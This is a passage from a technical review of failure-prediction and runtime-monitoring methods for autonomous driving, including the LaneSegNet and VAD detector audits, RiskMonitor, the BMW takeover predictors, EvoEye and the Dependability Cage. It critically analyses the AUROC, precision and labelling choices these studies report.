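Adding the internal features to the output summary changed AUROC by −0.014. Advani and colleagues resampled the test recordings 2,000 times to see how much of this could be chance, and the 95% interval ran from −0.035 to +0.008, which includes zero. When they trained the detectors five times from different starting points, the average change was +0.006, with an interval from −0.016 to +0.027. Combining the scores of two separately trained detectors raised AUROC by 0.007, again with an interval that included zero. With a fifth of the frames rejected, this combination lowered the failure rate among the rest from 32.86% to 32.78%.

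These intervals rule out a large benefit from internal access, but a gain of 0.01 or 0.02 remains possible.

Despite this result, LaneSegNet's internal features contain all the information in its lanes, because the network computes the lanes from them. But the detectors received only a summary of those features. Advani and colleagues pooled each bird's-eye-view feature over four quarters of the area around the car, then compressed the pooled values to 128 numbers. This summary can hardly show a kink in one lane edge, while the output summary measures smoothness directly. The output may just be a more convenient form of the same information.

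### Planning: a weak baseline would have reversed the conclusion

VAD's planning representation has 512 numbers, half describing the car in relation to other road users and half in relation to the map. The alternative has 24 numbers: nine for the car's state, three for the navigation command (such as "turn left") and twelve for the planned path of six points over three seconds.

Advani and colleagues tried six failure labels on recordings from nuScenes. Four of them compare VAD's planned path with the path the human driver took. The table gives AUROC for supervised detectors.

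| A frame is a failure if the planned path | Planning representation | Car state, command and path | All of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| is on average over 2 m from the human's, or adds a collision | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| is on average over 2 m from the human's | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| ends over 1 m to the side of the human's | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| ends over 10° off the human's heading | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
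| passes within 1 m of a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not given |
| touches the road boundary where the human's doesn't | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

Adding the planning representation never produced a statistically significant gain, and it slightly lowered the AUROC in four of the five rows with a combined score. Novelty was useless for this planner. On the label in the first row, its AUROC was 0.500 with image features and 0.526 with bird's-eye-view features, where 0.5 is chance.

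The experiment's apparent result depends on the choice of baseline. On that same label, a detector with only the car's state and the command reached 0.753, and one with only the planned path and the command reached 0.815. Both are below the planning representation's 0.844, so anyone who tested only these baselines would have concluded that internal access helps. A detector with all three inputs reached 0.900. The improvement from combining them is plausible because a planned path often looks wrong only in relation to the car's speed. A path that covers 15 metres in three seconds is normal for a car travelling at 5 metres per second, but requires hard braking at 15 metres per second.

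By this standard, many earlier comparisons are too weak to show that a detector needs to see inside the model. Rahman and colleagues, for example, compared their activation-based monitor for object detection with average confidence alone and with a box count alone.

### Discarding the riskiest fifth

AUROC doesn't directly show how much safer the remaining plans would be if the car discarded the riskiest ones. Under the label in the first row of the table, 1,606 of the 5,119 test frames (31.4%) are failures. Suppose the car discards the riskiest 20% of plans, or 1,024 frames, and keeps the other 4,095.

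Discarding frames at random would leave the failure rate at 31.4%. A perfect detector would discard only failures, but there are 1,606 failures and only 1,024 discarded frames, so 582 failures would remain among the other 4,095 frames, a rate of 14.2%.

The detector that uses the car's state, the command and the planned path lowers the rate to 17.1%, 83% of the way from random to perfect. About 908 of the 1,024 frames it discards are failures. The rate falls to 20.0% with the planning representation alone and to 17.6% with all the inputs combined.

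This is a strong result for a detector with 24 inputs, but about one in six accepted plans still fails. The calculation also assumes that something else can drive a fifth of the time.

### Is the comparison circular?

The best VAD detector takes the planned path as input, and the distance between that path and the human driver's defines most of the failure labels. The detector therefore already has one of the two paths needed to compute those labels.

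A human drove the car in the recordings, so the car's current speed and acceleration are a good guide to where the driver was about to go. A detector could project that motion forward and compare it with the planned path to estimate the error directly. As with Hecker and colleagues' 2018 predictor, this clue would disappear if the car were driving itself.

The same relative error is also more likely to be labelled a failure at higher speed. If the planner always chooses a speed 10% too high, the mean error is about 0.9 metres at 5 metres per second and 2.6 metres at 15, because the six points of the path are 1.75 seconds ahead on average. With a threshold of 2 metres, only the faster car's path is labelled a failure. Differences in speed or timing also dominate the error in practice. After three seconds, 79.2% of planned paths were more than 1 metre ahead of or behind the human's, while 31.5%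 were more than 1 metre to the side.

Advani and colleagues acknowledge the circularity and address it with the last two labels in the table. One measures the smallest distance between the car's planned position and the real positions of vehicles and pedestrians, and 12.8% of frames fail it. The other uses the map to check whether the car would touch the edge of the road, and 15.3% fail. The detector with 24 inputs receives neither the positions of other road users nor the map.

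On the boundary label, the simple inputs scored 0.818, the planning representation scored 0.780, and the two combined scored 0.802. This is the more convincing result because half of the planning representation describes the car in relation to the map, so internal access should be most likely to help here.

The results for the clearance label are less conclusive. The representation and the simple inputs both scored about 0.70, and a separate detector that received VAD's internal descriptions of 32 road users scored 0.697. Advani and colleagues list no combined score for clearance, so their results show only that the two sources predict failure about equally well for this label. Each source could be predicting different failures, in which case combining them would help.

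### Turns and straight roads

The planning representation's highest score is 0.910, for predicting errors in VAD's heading, but the navigation command alone reaches 0.795. Heading errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so a detector can score well just by recognising a turn.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Of 1,000 frames, 800 are on straight roads, and 16 of those are failures. The other 200 are in turns, and 80 of those are failures. A detector gives every turn frame a score of 1 and every straight frame a score of 0. A random failure is a turn frame with probability 80/96, and a random non-failure is a straight frame with probability 784/904, so the failure gets the higher score in 72.3% of pairs. Another 25.5% of pairs are ties, which count half. The AUROC is therefore 0.723 + 0.128 = 0.85, although the detector can't distinguish failures from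 non-failures among the turn frames.

Advani and colleagues checked for this by testing sharply curved paths separately, and found every detector close to chance. For errors to the side, the failure rate rose from 24.7% on nearly straight paths to 52.5% on sharply curved ones, and the best AUROC fell to about 0.70 on the sharply curved paths. Any detector with a high pooled score needs the same check.

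### Combining novelty with predicted violations

In *REDOUBT*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that methods designed for forecasting on recorded data are poorly suited to planning, because a planner works in closed loop. Their detector combines a novelty score with a supervised prediction of unsafe driving, both of which use the planner's internal representation.

The novelty score comes from flow matching, a way of training image generators and similar models. A network learns a velocity field u that gradually moves points from a simple, known distribution to the distribution of the planner's representations, over a time t that runs from 0 to 1. To score a scene with representation z₁, the detector runs the flow backwards to its starting point z₀:

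log p(z₁) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫₀¹ ∇·u(z_t) dt

The first term measures how common the starting point is in the simple distribution. The integral corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around the point. A low result means the scene is unfamiliar.

The supervised part learns to predict collisions and departures from the drivable area, without needing recorded crashes. Wang and colleagues cover the car's outline with circles of radius R and, along the planned path, measure the distance d from each circle's centre to the nearest obstacle or road edge. Where d is less than R, the penalty is exp(R − d) − 1 for obstacles and R − d for road edges. A path whose average penalty exceeds a threshold becomes a positive training example.

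They tested this on four planners with nuPlan, a dataset and simulator for planning. They treated the rarer half of its scenario types, about 5% of the data, as unfamiliar. In simulations where other traffic reacted to the car, their method's average AUROC for recognising unfamiliar scenarios was 0.821, compared with 0.757 for the Gaussian mixture of Wiederer and colleagues. Their method averaged 0.757 for predicting collisions that were the car's fault and 0.795 for predicting when the car would leave the drivable area. Catching 95% of the at-fault collisions would mean raising a false alarm in 58% of the cases without such a collision.

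The headline recall of 90.5% is based on a much broader definition of failure. Wang and colleagues count every unfamiliar scenario as potentially unsafe, even if the planner drives through it without a violation. Of the 90.5 percentage points, 89.4 come from unfamiliar scenarios and only 1.2 from violations in familiar ones (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). Based on the published figures, the 9.5% of unsafe cases that the detector missed could all have been violations in familiar scenarios, in which case it caught only about 11% of those violations. Wang and colleagues also don't report a false-alarm rate for the combined detector.

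Besides internal features, REDOUBT uses one output, the probabilities that the planner assigns to its candidate paths. Removing them lowered the AUROC for collisions from 0.757 to 0.721. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether adding internal features would improve a strong detector based on outputs.

### Predicting the planner's collision loss

RiskMonitor provides the strongest case for using internal features, and the audit describes it as the closest earlier work to its VAD experiments. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RiskMonitor. It uses loss prediction, which trains a second network on the main network's internal features to estimate the main network's loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce.

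A planner has hundreds of losses, and RiskMonitor predicts only the one that penalises collisions. That loss adds up the overlaps between the car's planned position and other road users. It doesn't include speed, so its size is a poor guide to how bad a crash would be. Xiong and colleagues therefore predict only whether the loss is positive. Their test label has a margin of 1 metre, so a close pass also counts as a collision.

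RiskMonitor-T receives only tokens, which are lists of numbers that the planner uses internally, one for its plan and others for each road user. An attention layer learns which road users matter for the plan. RiskMonitor-G also receives outputs: the predicted positions of each road user relative to the planned path at six future moments. It computes

risk = σ(s + max(r₁, r₂, …, r_N))

where s is a score for the whole scene, r is a score for each of the N road users, and σ converts the sum into a probability. It uses the maximum because one collision is enough.

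The table compares both with a fixed rule that checks whether the planner's predictions of other road users overlap its planned path. Each cell gives AUROC, then average precision. The chance level for average precision is between 0.074 and 0.081.

| Planner | Overlap rule | Tokens only | Tokens and geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.786 / 0.366 | 0.824 / 0.360 | 0.903 / 0.618 |
| VAD | 0.716 / 0.379 | 0.851 / 0.402 | 0.907 / 0.510 |
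| GenAD | 0.769 / 0.442 | 0.873 / 0.461 | 0.903 / 0.560 |
| SparseDrive | 0.778 / 0.475 | 0.876 / 0.460 | 0.908 / 0.546 |

The tokens alone did not beat the rule in average precision by a statistically significant margin on any of the four planners. Adding the geometry to the tokens helped significantly on all four. The rule is precise when it raises an alarm, but it gives no score to about half of the collisions.

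Uncertainty did much worse here than in the lane-keeping simulator. The spread of the final planned positions from five retrained planners had an AUROC of 0.599 for UniAD and 0.627 for VAD. On an empty road, the planners can differ in how far the car will travel, which creates a large spread without any risk of collision.

Xiong and colleagues also measured false alarms by counting consecutive alarms as one event. RiskMonitor-G detected 34% to 54% of the episodes in which the plan led to a collision with one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% with one every 30 seconds. They say these figures don't establish that the detector is ready for use, and that 50 minutes of test driving is too short to measure a rate such as one false alarm an hour.

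They then let alarms stop the car in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that places another road user on a collision course. UniAD's collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7% with RiskMonitor-G, 26.5% with tokens only and 33.3% with the overlap rule. All the scenarios are dangerous, so the test doesn't penalize unnecessary stops, and the comparison doesn't include a car that always brakes. When the other vehicle approached head-on, tokens alone gave a lower collision rate than tokens with geometry (43.6% against 55.6%), possibly because the predicted positions of a fast oncoming car are less reliable.

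### Whether stronger detectors would change the answer

RiskMonitor casts doubt on the audit's clearance result. Both studies used VAD on nuScenes and tried to detect when its plan comes within a metre of another road user. Xiong and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.851 from internal tokens, while Advani and colleagues got about 0.70. Their labels and test frames differ in detail, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that the audit's detectors missed much of the available information. Advani and colleagues describe their detectors as deliberately light and don't claim to have tried every design.

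The audit's 24 simple inputs were also incomplete for this label, because they leave out VAD's predictions of where other road users will go. The geometry in RiskMonitor-G includes these predictions, and it raised the AUROC for VAD from 0.851 to 0.907.

Xiong and colleagues call the tokens and the geometry complementary, but they show only that adding geometry improves a detector that uses tokens. To show that tokens also improve a detector that already has the geometry, they would need to train RiskMonitor-G without the tokens, and they report no such version. The overlap rule is a poor substitute for that version because it doesn't learn.

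Internal features are most likely to help with objects that the planner failed to detect, since no output describes them. These objects account for 11% to 21% of the collisions in the RiskMonitor study. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the detector that used only tokens caught 52% of these collisions for SparseDrive but 12.5% for UniAD, which passes on only the road users it is tracking. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the tokens contain some information about undetected objects. Alternatively, planners may miss more objects in crowded scenes, and the tokens for detected objects would show that a scene is crowded.

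The audit covers only two networks, and its planning tests are all open loop. nuScenes may also favour simple inputs. Advani and colleagues point out that the planner AD-MLP performs competitively on it using only the car's own motion as input. The car's speed and planned path might reveal less about the next failure in dense traffic or an unfamiliar city, and neither study tested its detectors on such a shift.

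## Predicting failures of complete driving systems

A complete driving system combines perception, prediction, planning and control, and a dangerous situation can start in any of them. Test fleets already record many such situations, because a safety driver takes over when the system can't handle one. *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Kuhn, Hofbauer et al., 2020) uses these takeovers, known in the industry as disengagements, to train a supervised error predictor. Labeling takes almost no extra work, since the safety driver has to be there anyway. According to the Technical University of Munich's press release *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, every critical situation on a test drive adds a training example, and central storage lets each car learn from the whole fleet.

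### Seven seconds before a takeover

No public recordings of real takeovers existed, so Kuhn and colleagues used three months of drives by BMW research vehicles. Their detector treats the car as a black box, receiving only the vehicle's state and the number of objects the car has detected. It predicted takeovers up to seven seconds ahead with more than 80% accuracy. *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2021) describes a second detector, which uses the sequence of paths the car plans to drive.

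Kuhn (2022) gives fuller results in his dissertation, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, which covers six months of BMW test drives on city streets and motorways around Munich, in snow, rain, fog and sun. The drives included 2,549 takeovers. He labelled the ten seconds before each takeover as a failure, then randomly sampled the same number of ten-second stretches from uninterrupted driving. The two sets total about 14 hours.

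The dissertation's state detector is an LSTM that outputs a probability of failure ten times a second. Its inputs are three seconds of speed, steering angle, forward and sideways acceleration, and angular speed, without the object counts. The detector averages its last 30 outputs so that a bump in the road doesn't set off an alarm. It was right 78.2% of the time, a little less than in 2020, but both the data and the inputs had changed.

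A separate detector takes four greyscale images from the front camera, one second apart, and subtracts each from the next. The three differences become the red, green and blue channels of a single image, so an ordinary image classifier can use the movement in the scene.

Kuhn compared both detectors with two methods that need no recorded failures. One trains a separate steering network and measures how much its steering differs from the car's. The other trains five steering networks and uses the spread of their predictions.

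| Detector | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with a second network | 56.6% | 0.578 |
| Spread of five networks | 63.1% | 0.635 |
| Vehicle state | 78.2% | 0.846 |
| Camera images | 83.6% | 0.917 |

The ensemble did far worse here than in the lane-keeping simulator, where small ensembles caught most failures. But these five networks never drove the BMWs, and they predicted only a steering angle. They may agree on steering even when the driving system can't decide whether to enter a junction.

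For the planned paths, Kuhn added another month of driving and found 2,624 takeovers. Each path has 30 points covering the next three seconds, and the car plans a new one every tenth of a second. In one of his examples, the car repeatedly plans a lane change to the left but never completes it. It eventually abandons the attempt, and the driver then takes over. The problem barely shows in the steering as it develops, but successive plans contradict one another.

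The average curvature of planned paths was about 25° in uninterrupted driving and more than 45° in the last four seconds before a takeover. (These are probably totals for each path. The printed formula averages the angle at each point, but a path that turned 25° at every point would make almost two full circles.) The path detector reached an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.852 for the state detector on the same recordings. The path detector did better when the takeover was at least three seconds away, and the state detector did slightly better closer to the takeover.

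Combining state, images and paths raised accuracy to 89.1%. The combined detector predicted more than 86% of takeovers seven seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate below 15%.

Seven seconds before a takeover is the earliest moment these recordings can test, because the detectors use three of the ten seconds as input. Alarms that early also raise doubts about what the detectors predict, since the cars began to slow down, on average, about six seconds before a takeover. An alarm at seven seconds must often be a response to the kind of place the car is in, such as a junction or a building site, before much has gone wrong.

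A detector can score fairly well by recognising slow, complicated streets, because uninterrupted driving was faster on average. The detectors' mistakes fit this explanation, since the state detector tended to miss takeovers at high speed and raise false alarms in slow traffic. Heat maps also show that the image classifiers relied on traffic lights, the cars ahead and, in one scene, a crane. Kuhn tested something close to this explanation with a simple classifier that received only the length and curvature of one planned path, which roughly indicate the planned speed and the sharpness of the bend. It reached 0.719. The full path detector scored clearly higher, but those two numbers were enough to achieve more than half of its advantage over chance.

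A fairer comparison would match each takeover with an uneventful drive through the same junction. It would also keep all recordings from one location in the same part of the data split. The dissertation describes using 80% of the data for training and 10% each for validation and testing, but doesn't mention location. Test cars often repeat their routes, so the same places may appear in both the training and test data.

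Half of the test stretches end in a takeover, so a recall of 86% and a false-alarm rate of 15% give a precision of about 85%. If a takeover happened once every ten minutes (one stretch in 60), precision would fall to about 9%, and the alarm would be on for roughly nine minutes of every hour.

### What a takeover misses and what it wrongly includes

A takeover label mixes two kinds of event. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' definition, reproduced in *Developing IncidentUI* (2023), counts both automatic takeovers, when the technology detects its own failure, and manual takeovers, when the driver has to take over for safety. Kuhn also includes both. Manual takeovers are much more valuable to predict, because the car would otherwise have carried on. An automatic takeover means that a safety check already in the car has worked. That check might require a minimum distance to other vehicles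 or a minimum confidence in detected objects. A detector that predicts automatic takeovers gains time but finds no failure the car would have missed.

The share of takeovers that drivers initiate varies widely. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites a sample of Waymo's reports from 2014 to 2016 in which drivers initiated about half of the takeovers, and a later sample of Californian data in which they initiated 25%. In the later sample, planning problems caused 35% of takeovers, hardware and software problems 26%, perception problems 21% and control problems 7%. A detector that uses the front camera has little chance of predicting a software fault on an empty road. The results above pool all takeovers, so a high recall could come mainly from the automatic ones.

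Many takeovers were also unnecessary. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports simulations by Google and Waymo which suggested that about one in five manual takeovers would otherwise have ended in a collision. If 20 of the 100 manual takeovers in a test set prevented a collision, a detector could miss all 20, predict the other 80, and still have a recall of 80%.

The threshold for taking over varies between drivers and over time. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* points out that drivers may intervene less as they come to trust a vehicle, even if the software hasn't changed. A detector trained on a nervous driver's takeovers partly learns how readily that driver intervenes.

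It may be possible to clean the labels afterwards. *DRARL* (2025), a method for improving a driving policy from its takeovers, generates 1,000 possible future states for each nearby road user and checks whether that road user did something unexpected. In one case, a pedestrian who should have given way sped up instead. The method correctly identified 2,221 of 2,400 frames (92.5%) from takeovers the paper calls "casual". Assuming that only objects within 20 metres can cause a takeover raised this to 99.7%. But both figures come only from casual takeovers, so they don't measure how many serious ones the method would throw out. The 20-metre limit makes such mistakes more likely, since a car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 1.4 seconds.

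The opposite error is harder to correct, because a failure without a takeover isn't labelled in the data. Videos of public road tests often show a screen with the car's own picture of its surroundings. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) explains that an attentive viewer can find perception errors by comparing this picture with the street. The driver takes over in only some of those cases. If the car overlooks a parked van but happens to pass it safely, the recording counts as successful driving, and the detector learns that such scenes are safe.

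A takeover also prevents anyone from seeing what the car would have done next, which would show whether the takeover was needed. One way to estimate this is to re-run the scene in simulation without the takeover, as Google and Waymo did. This could give each takeover a second label, collision or no collision, although the label would depend on how realistically the simulated road users behave.

### EvoEye: a detector that looks for its own mistakes

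In a simulator, nobody has to intervene, so the run continues until the car crashes or completes the scenario. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) used such runs to train a failure detector for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. They ran Apollo in CARLA with its own perception switched on, whereas much earlier work fed it a perfect list of objects from the simulator.

The detector, FusionMonitor, reads messages that pass between Apollo's modules: detected objects, their predicted movements, the planned path, and steering and braking commands. A small network processes five successive frames, recorded at 20 frames per second, and outputs the risk of a collision within three seconds. A frame counts as unsafe if a collision follows within that time. Processing takes 2.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

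Cheng and colleagues used two kinds of scene. In the first, six other vehicles overtake, brake suddenly and cut in on a motorway, and 20 adjustable settings control where and when. In the second, which has 10 settings, Apollo crosses a junction without a protected right of way while five vehicles turn and cross around it. They recorded 12 hours of each scene with random settings, trained on the first six hours, and used the rest to choose thresholds and to test. The motorway test had 75 runs with 25 collisions, and the junction test had 132 runs with 99 collisions.

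The table compares FusionMonitor with three methods: time to collision (TTC), a standard set of safe-distance rules (RSS), and an autoencoder's reconstruction error on the same module messages. It shows AUROC for single frames, along with recall and precision at thresholds meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Detector | Motorway | Junction |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0% / 0% / 0.558 | 35.0% / 51.3% / 0.857 |
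| Safe-distance rules | 0% / 0% / 0.599 | 2.0% / 40.5% / 0.506 |
| Autoencoder | 11.1% / 5.7% / 0.579 | 23.4% / 32.6% / 0.714 |
| FusionMonitor | 48.9% / 21.7% / 0.774 | 64.8% / 71.1% / 0.918 |
| FusionMonitor after retraining | 56.4% / 24.8% / 0.800 | 75.0% / 68.5% / 0.943 |

FusionMonitor's headline gain of 37.8 percentage points is the difference between 48.9% and 11.1% on the motorway, before any retraining. The method it beat was little better than chance there. At the junction, the gain over time to collision was 29.8 points.

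Supervision probably explains most of the difference. FusionMonitor was trained on labelled collisions from the same kind of scene, while the autoencoder saw only collision-free frames and the two rule-based methods had no training. On the motorway, a version of FusionMonitor that received only the detected objects had an F1 score of 28.3%, compared with 30.1% for the full version and 7.5% for the autoencoder. The other messages helped more at the junction, where they raised F1 from 62.0% to 67.8%.

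### Searching for scenes the detector gets wrong

Retraining works through a loop, which Cheng and colleagues call self-evolution:

1. The program runs the current detector on every recorded scene and calculates its average error, (|ŷ₁ − y₁| + … + |ŷₙ − yₙ|) / n. Here ŷ is the predicted risk for a frame, and y is 1 if the frame is unsafe and 0 if it isn't.
2. It picks a recorded scene at random and looks at others with similar settings. It adds the mean of their errors, rescaled to a common range, to the standard deviation.
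3. The higher this sum, the more likely the program is to try new settings close by. Otherwise it picks settings from anywhere in the allowed range.
4. It simulates the new scene and adds the recording to the training data.
5. After 20 new scenes, it retrains the detector and recalculates every error.

Suppose a chosen scene has two similar scenes with rescaled errors of 0.2 and 0.8. The mean of these errors is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.3, so the sum is 0.8. If the highest sum for any scene is 1, the program searches nearby with a probability of about 80%. The standard deviation matters because there is probably more to learn where small changes in the settings turn success into failure.

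The average error treats all frames alike. A motorway run lasts about 22 seconds, or around 430 frames, and only the last 60 before a collision are unsafe. A detector that gives every frame a risk of 0 misses the collision, but its average error is only 0.14. If it gives every frame of a safe run a risk of 0.2, its average error is higher, at 0.2, even though this may never trigger an alarm. The search can therefore select the safe run over the missed collision. Even so, removing the error from the search lowered F1 by more than three points in both scenes.

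The alternatives also used six hours of extra simulation. One used random settings, and the other used AVFuzzer, which searches for collisions whether or not the detector already predicts them. The table shows F1 for the whole test set and for a harder set of unsafe frames that the original detector missed and safe frames from the same runs.

| Source of extra data | Motorway, whole set | Motorway, hard set | Junction, whole set | Junction, hard set |
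|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1% | 0% | 67.8% | 0% |
| Random settings | 30.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% | 42.7% |
| AVFuzzer | 28.4% | 10.8% | 68.1% | 37.2% |
| EvoEye's search | 34.4% | 22.2% | 71.5% | 48.4% |

EvoEye's search did best in every column. Cheng and colleagues report its largest lead, 13.2 points over AVFuzzer, on the hard motorway set at a stricter threshold. The original detector scores zero on the hard set by construction, so EvoEye's results there should be compared with those of the other retrained detectors. On the whole test set, its lead over random settings falls to 4.4 points on the motorway and 2.2 at the junction.

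Training on six more hours of random motorway scenes did not improve F1 and lowered recall from 48.9% to 42.6%. Extra data of the same kind shouldn't make a detector worse, so results probably vary by several points between training runs. Cheng and colleagues repeated each retraining experiment three times but don't report the spread, and the motorway test contains only 25 collisions. At the junction, part of the 10.2-point rise in recall came from raising more alarms. The published precision and recall imply that the false-alarm rate there rose from about 4.8% to 6.2%.

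The same loop barely changed the autoencoder's F1, which fell slightly on the motorway and rose by 1.5 points at the junction. An autoencoder trained only on collision-free frames can't learn from a missed collision. Retraining SelfOracle had a similar limit, since it could only teach the detector which images to stop flagging.

### Early warnings and needless ones

Before retraining, FusionMonitor raised an alarm in all 25 motorway runs that ended in a collision and in 98 of the 99 such runs at the junction. Its median warning was 4.2 seconds on the motorway and 2.8 seconds at the junction, where time to collision gave a median warning of 1.1 seconds.

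However, its precision over whole runs implies that it also raised an alarm in about 42 of the 50 motorway runs without a collision (84%). Some of its early warnings before real collisions were therefore probably false alarms that happened to come first. The median of 4.2 seconds supports this, because the detector learned to recognise the last three seconds before a collision, so an alarm at 4.2 seconds counts as an error in the frame-by-frame results.

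An alarm that was always on would have an F1 of 50.0% for motorway runs and 85.7% for junction runs. FusionMonitor was only slightly better, at 54.3% and 87.9%. Time to collision also scored 85.7% for junction runs, because it raised an alarm in every one.

FusionMonitor is more useful at the junction with the stricter threshold, which was meant to give a 1% false-alarm rate. It caught 64 of the 99 collisions and raised a false alarm in only four of the 33 safe runs. Its F1 was lower, at 76.6%, but F1 is misleading when three quarters of the runs end in a crash. On the motorway, the stricter threshold still caused a false alarm in about 30 of the 50 safe runs.

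### From the simulator to the road

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that simulation can't fully reproduce real sensors and traffic. They also trained and tested the detector on the same two kinds of scene, with different settings, so even within CARLA the results don't show whether it would recognise a collision in another kind of scene, such as a roundabout.

Collisions are also far more common in the simulated traffic than in normal driving. At the junction, 15.3% of frames fell in the three seconds before a collision. If the share on a real road were one frame in 10,000, which would still be extremely dangerous driving, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 0.14%. Most real driving is easier than these scenes, so the false-alarm rate would probably fall too, but it would have to fall enormously to bring precision up to a useful level.

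Some of what the detector learned may not hold outside the simulator. The search at the junction varies only the other vehicles' speeds and start times, and those vehicles seem to follow their scripts whatever Apollo does. A human driver would often brake or swerve, so a pattern that reliably precedes a collision in CARLA may precede only a near miss on a street. Apollo's perception errors also come from simulated images and laser returns, and rain on a real lens could cause different errors.

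The method of collecting data can't move to the road unchanged either, because nobody can stage hundreds of near-collisions in traffic. A developer could instead copy the setting of each takeover into the simulator and let the program search variations of it. The situations would then come from a real fleet's driving, as in the BMW recordings, and the labels, like EvoEye's, would not depend on how readily a driver takes over. To measure the false-alarm rate, the developer could run the detector silently in cars with safety drivers. Neither the BMW work nor EvoEye showed its alarms to a driver in traffic.

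### Which errors matter to the planner

Even a detector with perfect labels for perception errors would raise many pointless alarms, because most errors don't change what the car should do. One way to judge an error is to ask how much worse the chosen plan is than the plan the car would have chosen if it had known the truth:

harm of an error = cost of the chosen plan − cost of the best plan

with both costs calculated for the real scene. Suppose a car misjudges a cyclist's position by two metres. If the cyclist is on a separate path, keeping the lane is still the best plan, and the harm is zero. If the cyclist is about to move into the lane, keeping it might cost 100 and slowing down 3, so the same two-metre error has a harm of 97. This is the distinction that per-frame accuracy missed in the example of the distant car and the pedestrian ahead.

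A car doesn't know the real scene while it is driving, so a detector has to estimate the harm or use a substitute. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib et al., 2026) uses the area the car is about to need as a substitute. This "Safe Zone" depends on the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size, and the detector ignores every object outside it.

Stopping distance rises steeply with speed. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 64 metres from 100 km/h, not counting reaction time. An undetected box 40 metres ahead is therefore urgent at 100 km/h but not yet at 50 km/h. The substitute's weakness is that it accounts only for the car's own movement. A vehicle approaching from the side at 50 km/h is 28 metres from the car's path two seconds before reaching it, and an error about that vehicle may matter before it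 enters the zone.

### What the car does after an alarm

Aslam and colleagues describe an architecture with two detectors and a different response for each.

The Function Monitor compares the objects that several perception networks report inside the Safe Zone. It raises an alarm if the reported class, distance or size of an object differs between networks by more than a limit set in a hazard analysis, and the car is then supposed to drop the network whose output differs from the majority. The Anomaly Monitor uses autoencoders and related networks to look for things absent from the training data. Its alarm is supposed to switch the car to a simpler perception system without machine learning, which clusters laser points and fits rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians. Both alarms also start a recording for later retraining, and a remote operator can stop the car or drive it from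 a control centre.

They tested the two detectors separately with a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, Germany. For the Function Monitor, they placed a box with a poster of a car in the vehicle's path. The camera-based network classified the poster as a truck, while the laser-based network did not assign it to any vehicle class. When the box entered the Safe Zone, this disagreement triggered an emergency stop.

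With only two networks, a disagreement shows that one of them is wrong but not which one, so stopping was the only sensible response. The planned step of dropping the faulty network would need at least three networks, so that a majority could identify it. Comparing networks also can't reveal an object that all of them miss. The stereo method for finding missed cars has the same limitation.

To test the Anomaly Monitor, a person lay down in the car's path. The detector flagged the unusual posture and the car made an emergency stop. Aslam and colleagues then retrained the perception network on the recording. On the second attempt, the network recognised the person as a pedestrian, and the Anomaly Monitor did not flag the person or trigger an emergency stop. This is the intended behaviour, but the person's safety now depends on the ordinary driving software. Repeating the test in the same place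 doesn't show whether the network would recognise someone lying on a different road, in different clothes, at night.

The tests were qualitative, with no recall or false-alarm rate, and Aslam and colleagues state that the switch to the fallback was "not yet validated". The switch is the part that most needs evidence, because a fallback that expects pedestrians to have a certain shape and size might fail to recognise someone lying down. The car would then hand over to a system no better at handling the scene that caused the alarm.

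Warnings often come too late for a person to take over. Kuhn's detectors give seven seconds of warning, which is plenty for an attentive safety driver, but he notes that someone who isn't watching the road can need up to half a minute to regain control. If the passenger is reading a book, the car would have to slow down or stop by itself.

An emergency stop works well in an empty car park but can cause a collision on a motorway. If every FusionMonitor alarm had triggered an emergency stop, Apollo would have braked hard among six other vehicles in at least 30 of the 50 motorway runs that it completed without a crash. Alarms did stop the car in the earlier simulator tests of detectors for end-to-end planners, but those tests had no penalty for needless stops either. Aslam and colleagues plan to test the full system on public roads, including the switch to the fallback. They will need to count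 needless stops as well as avoided hazards.
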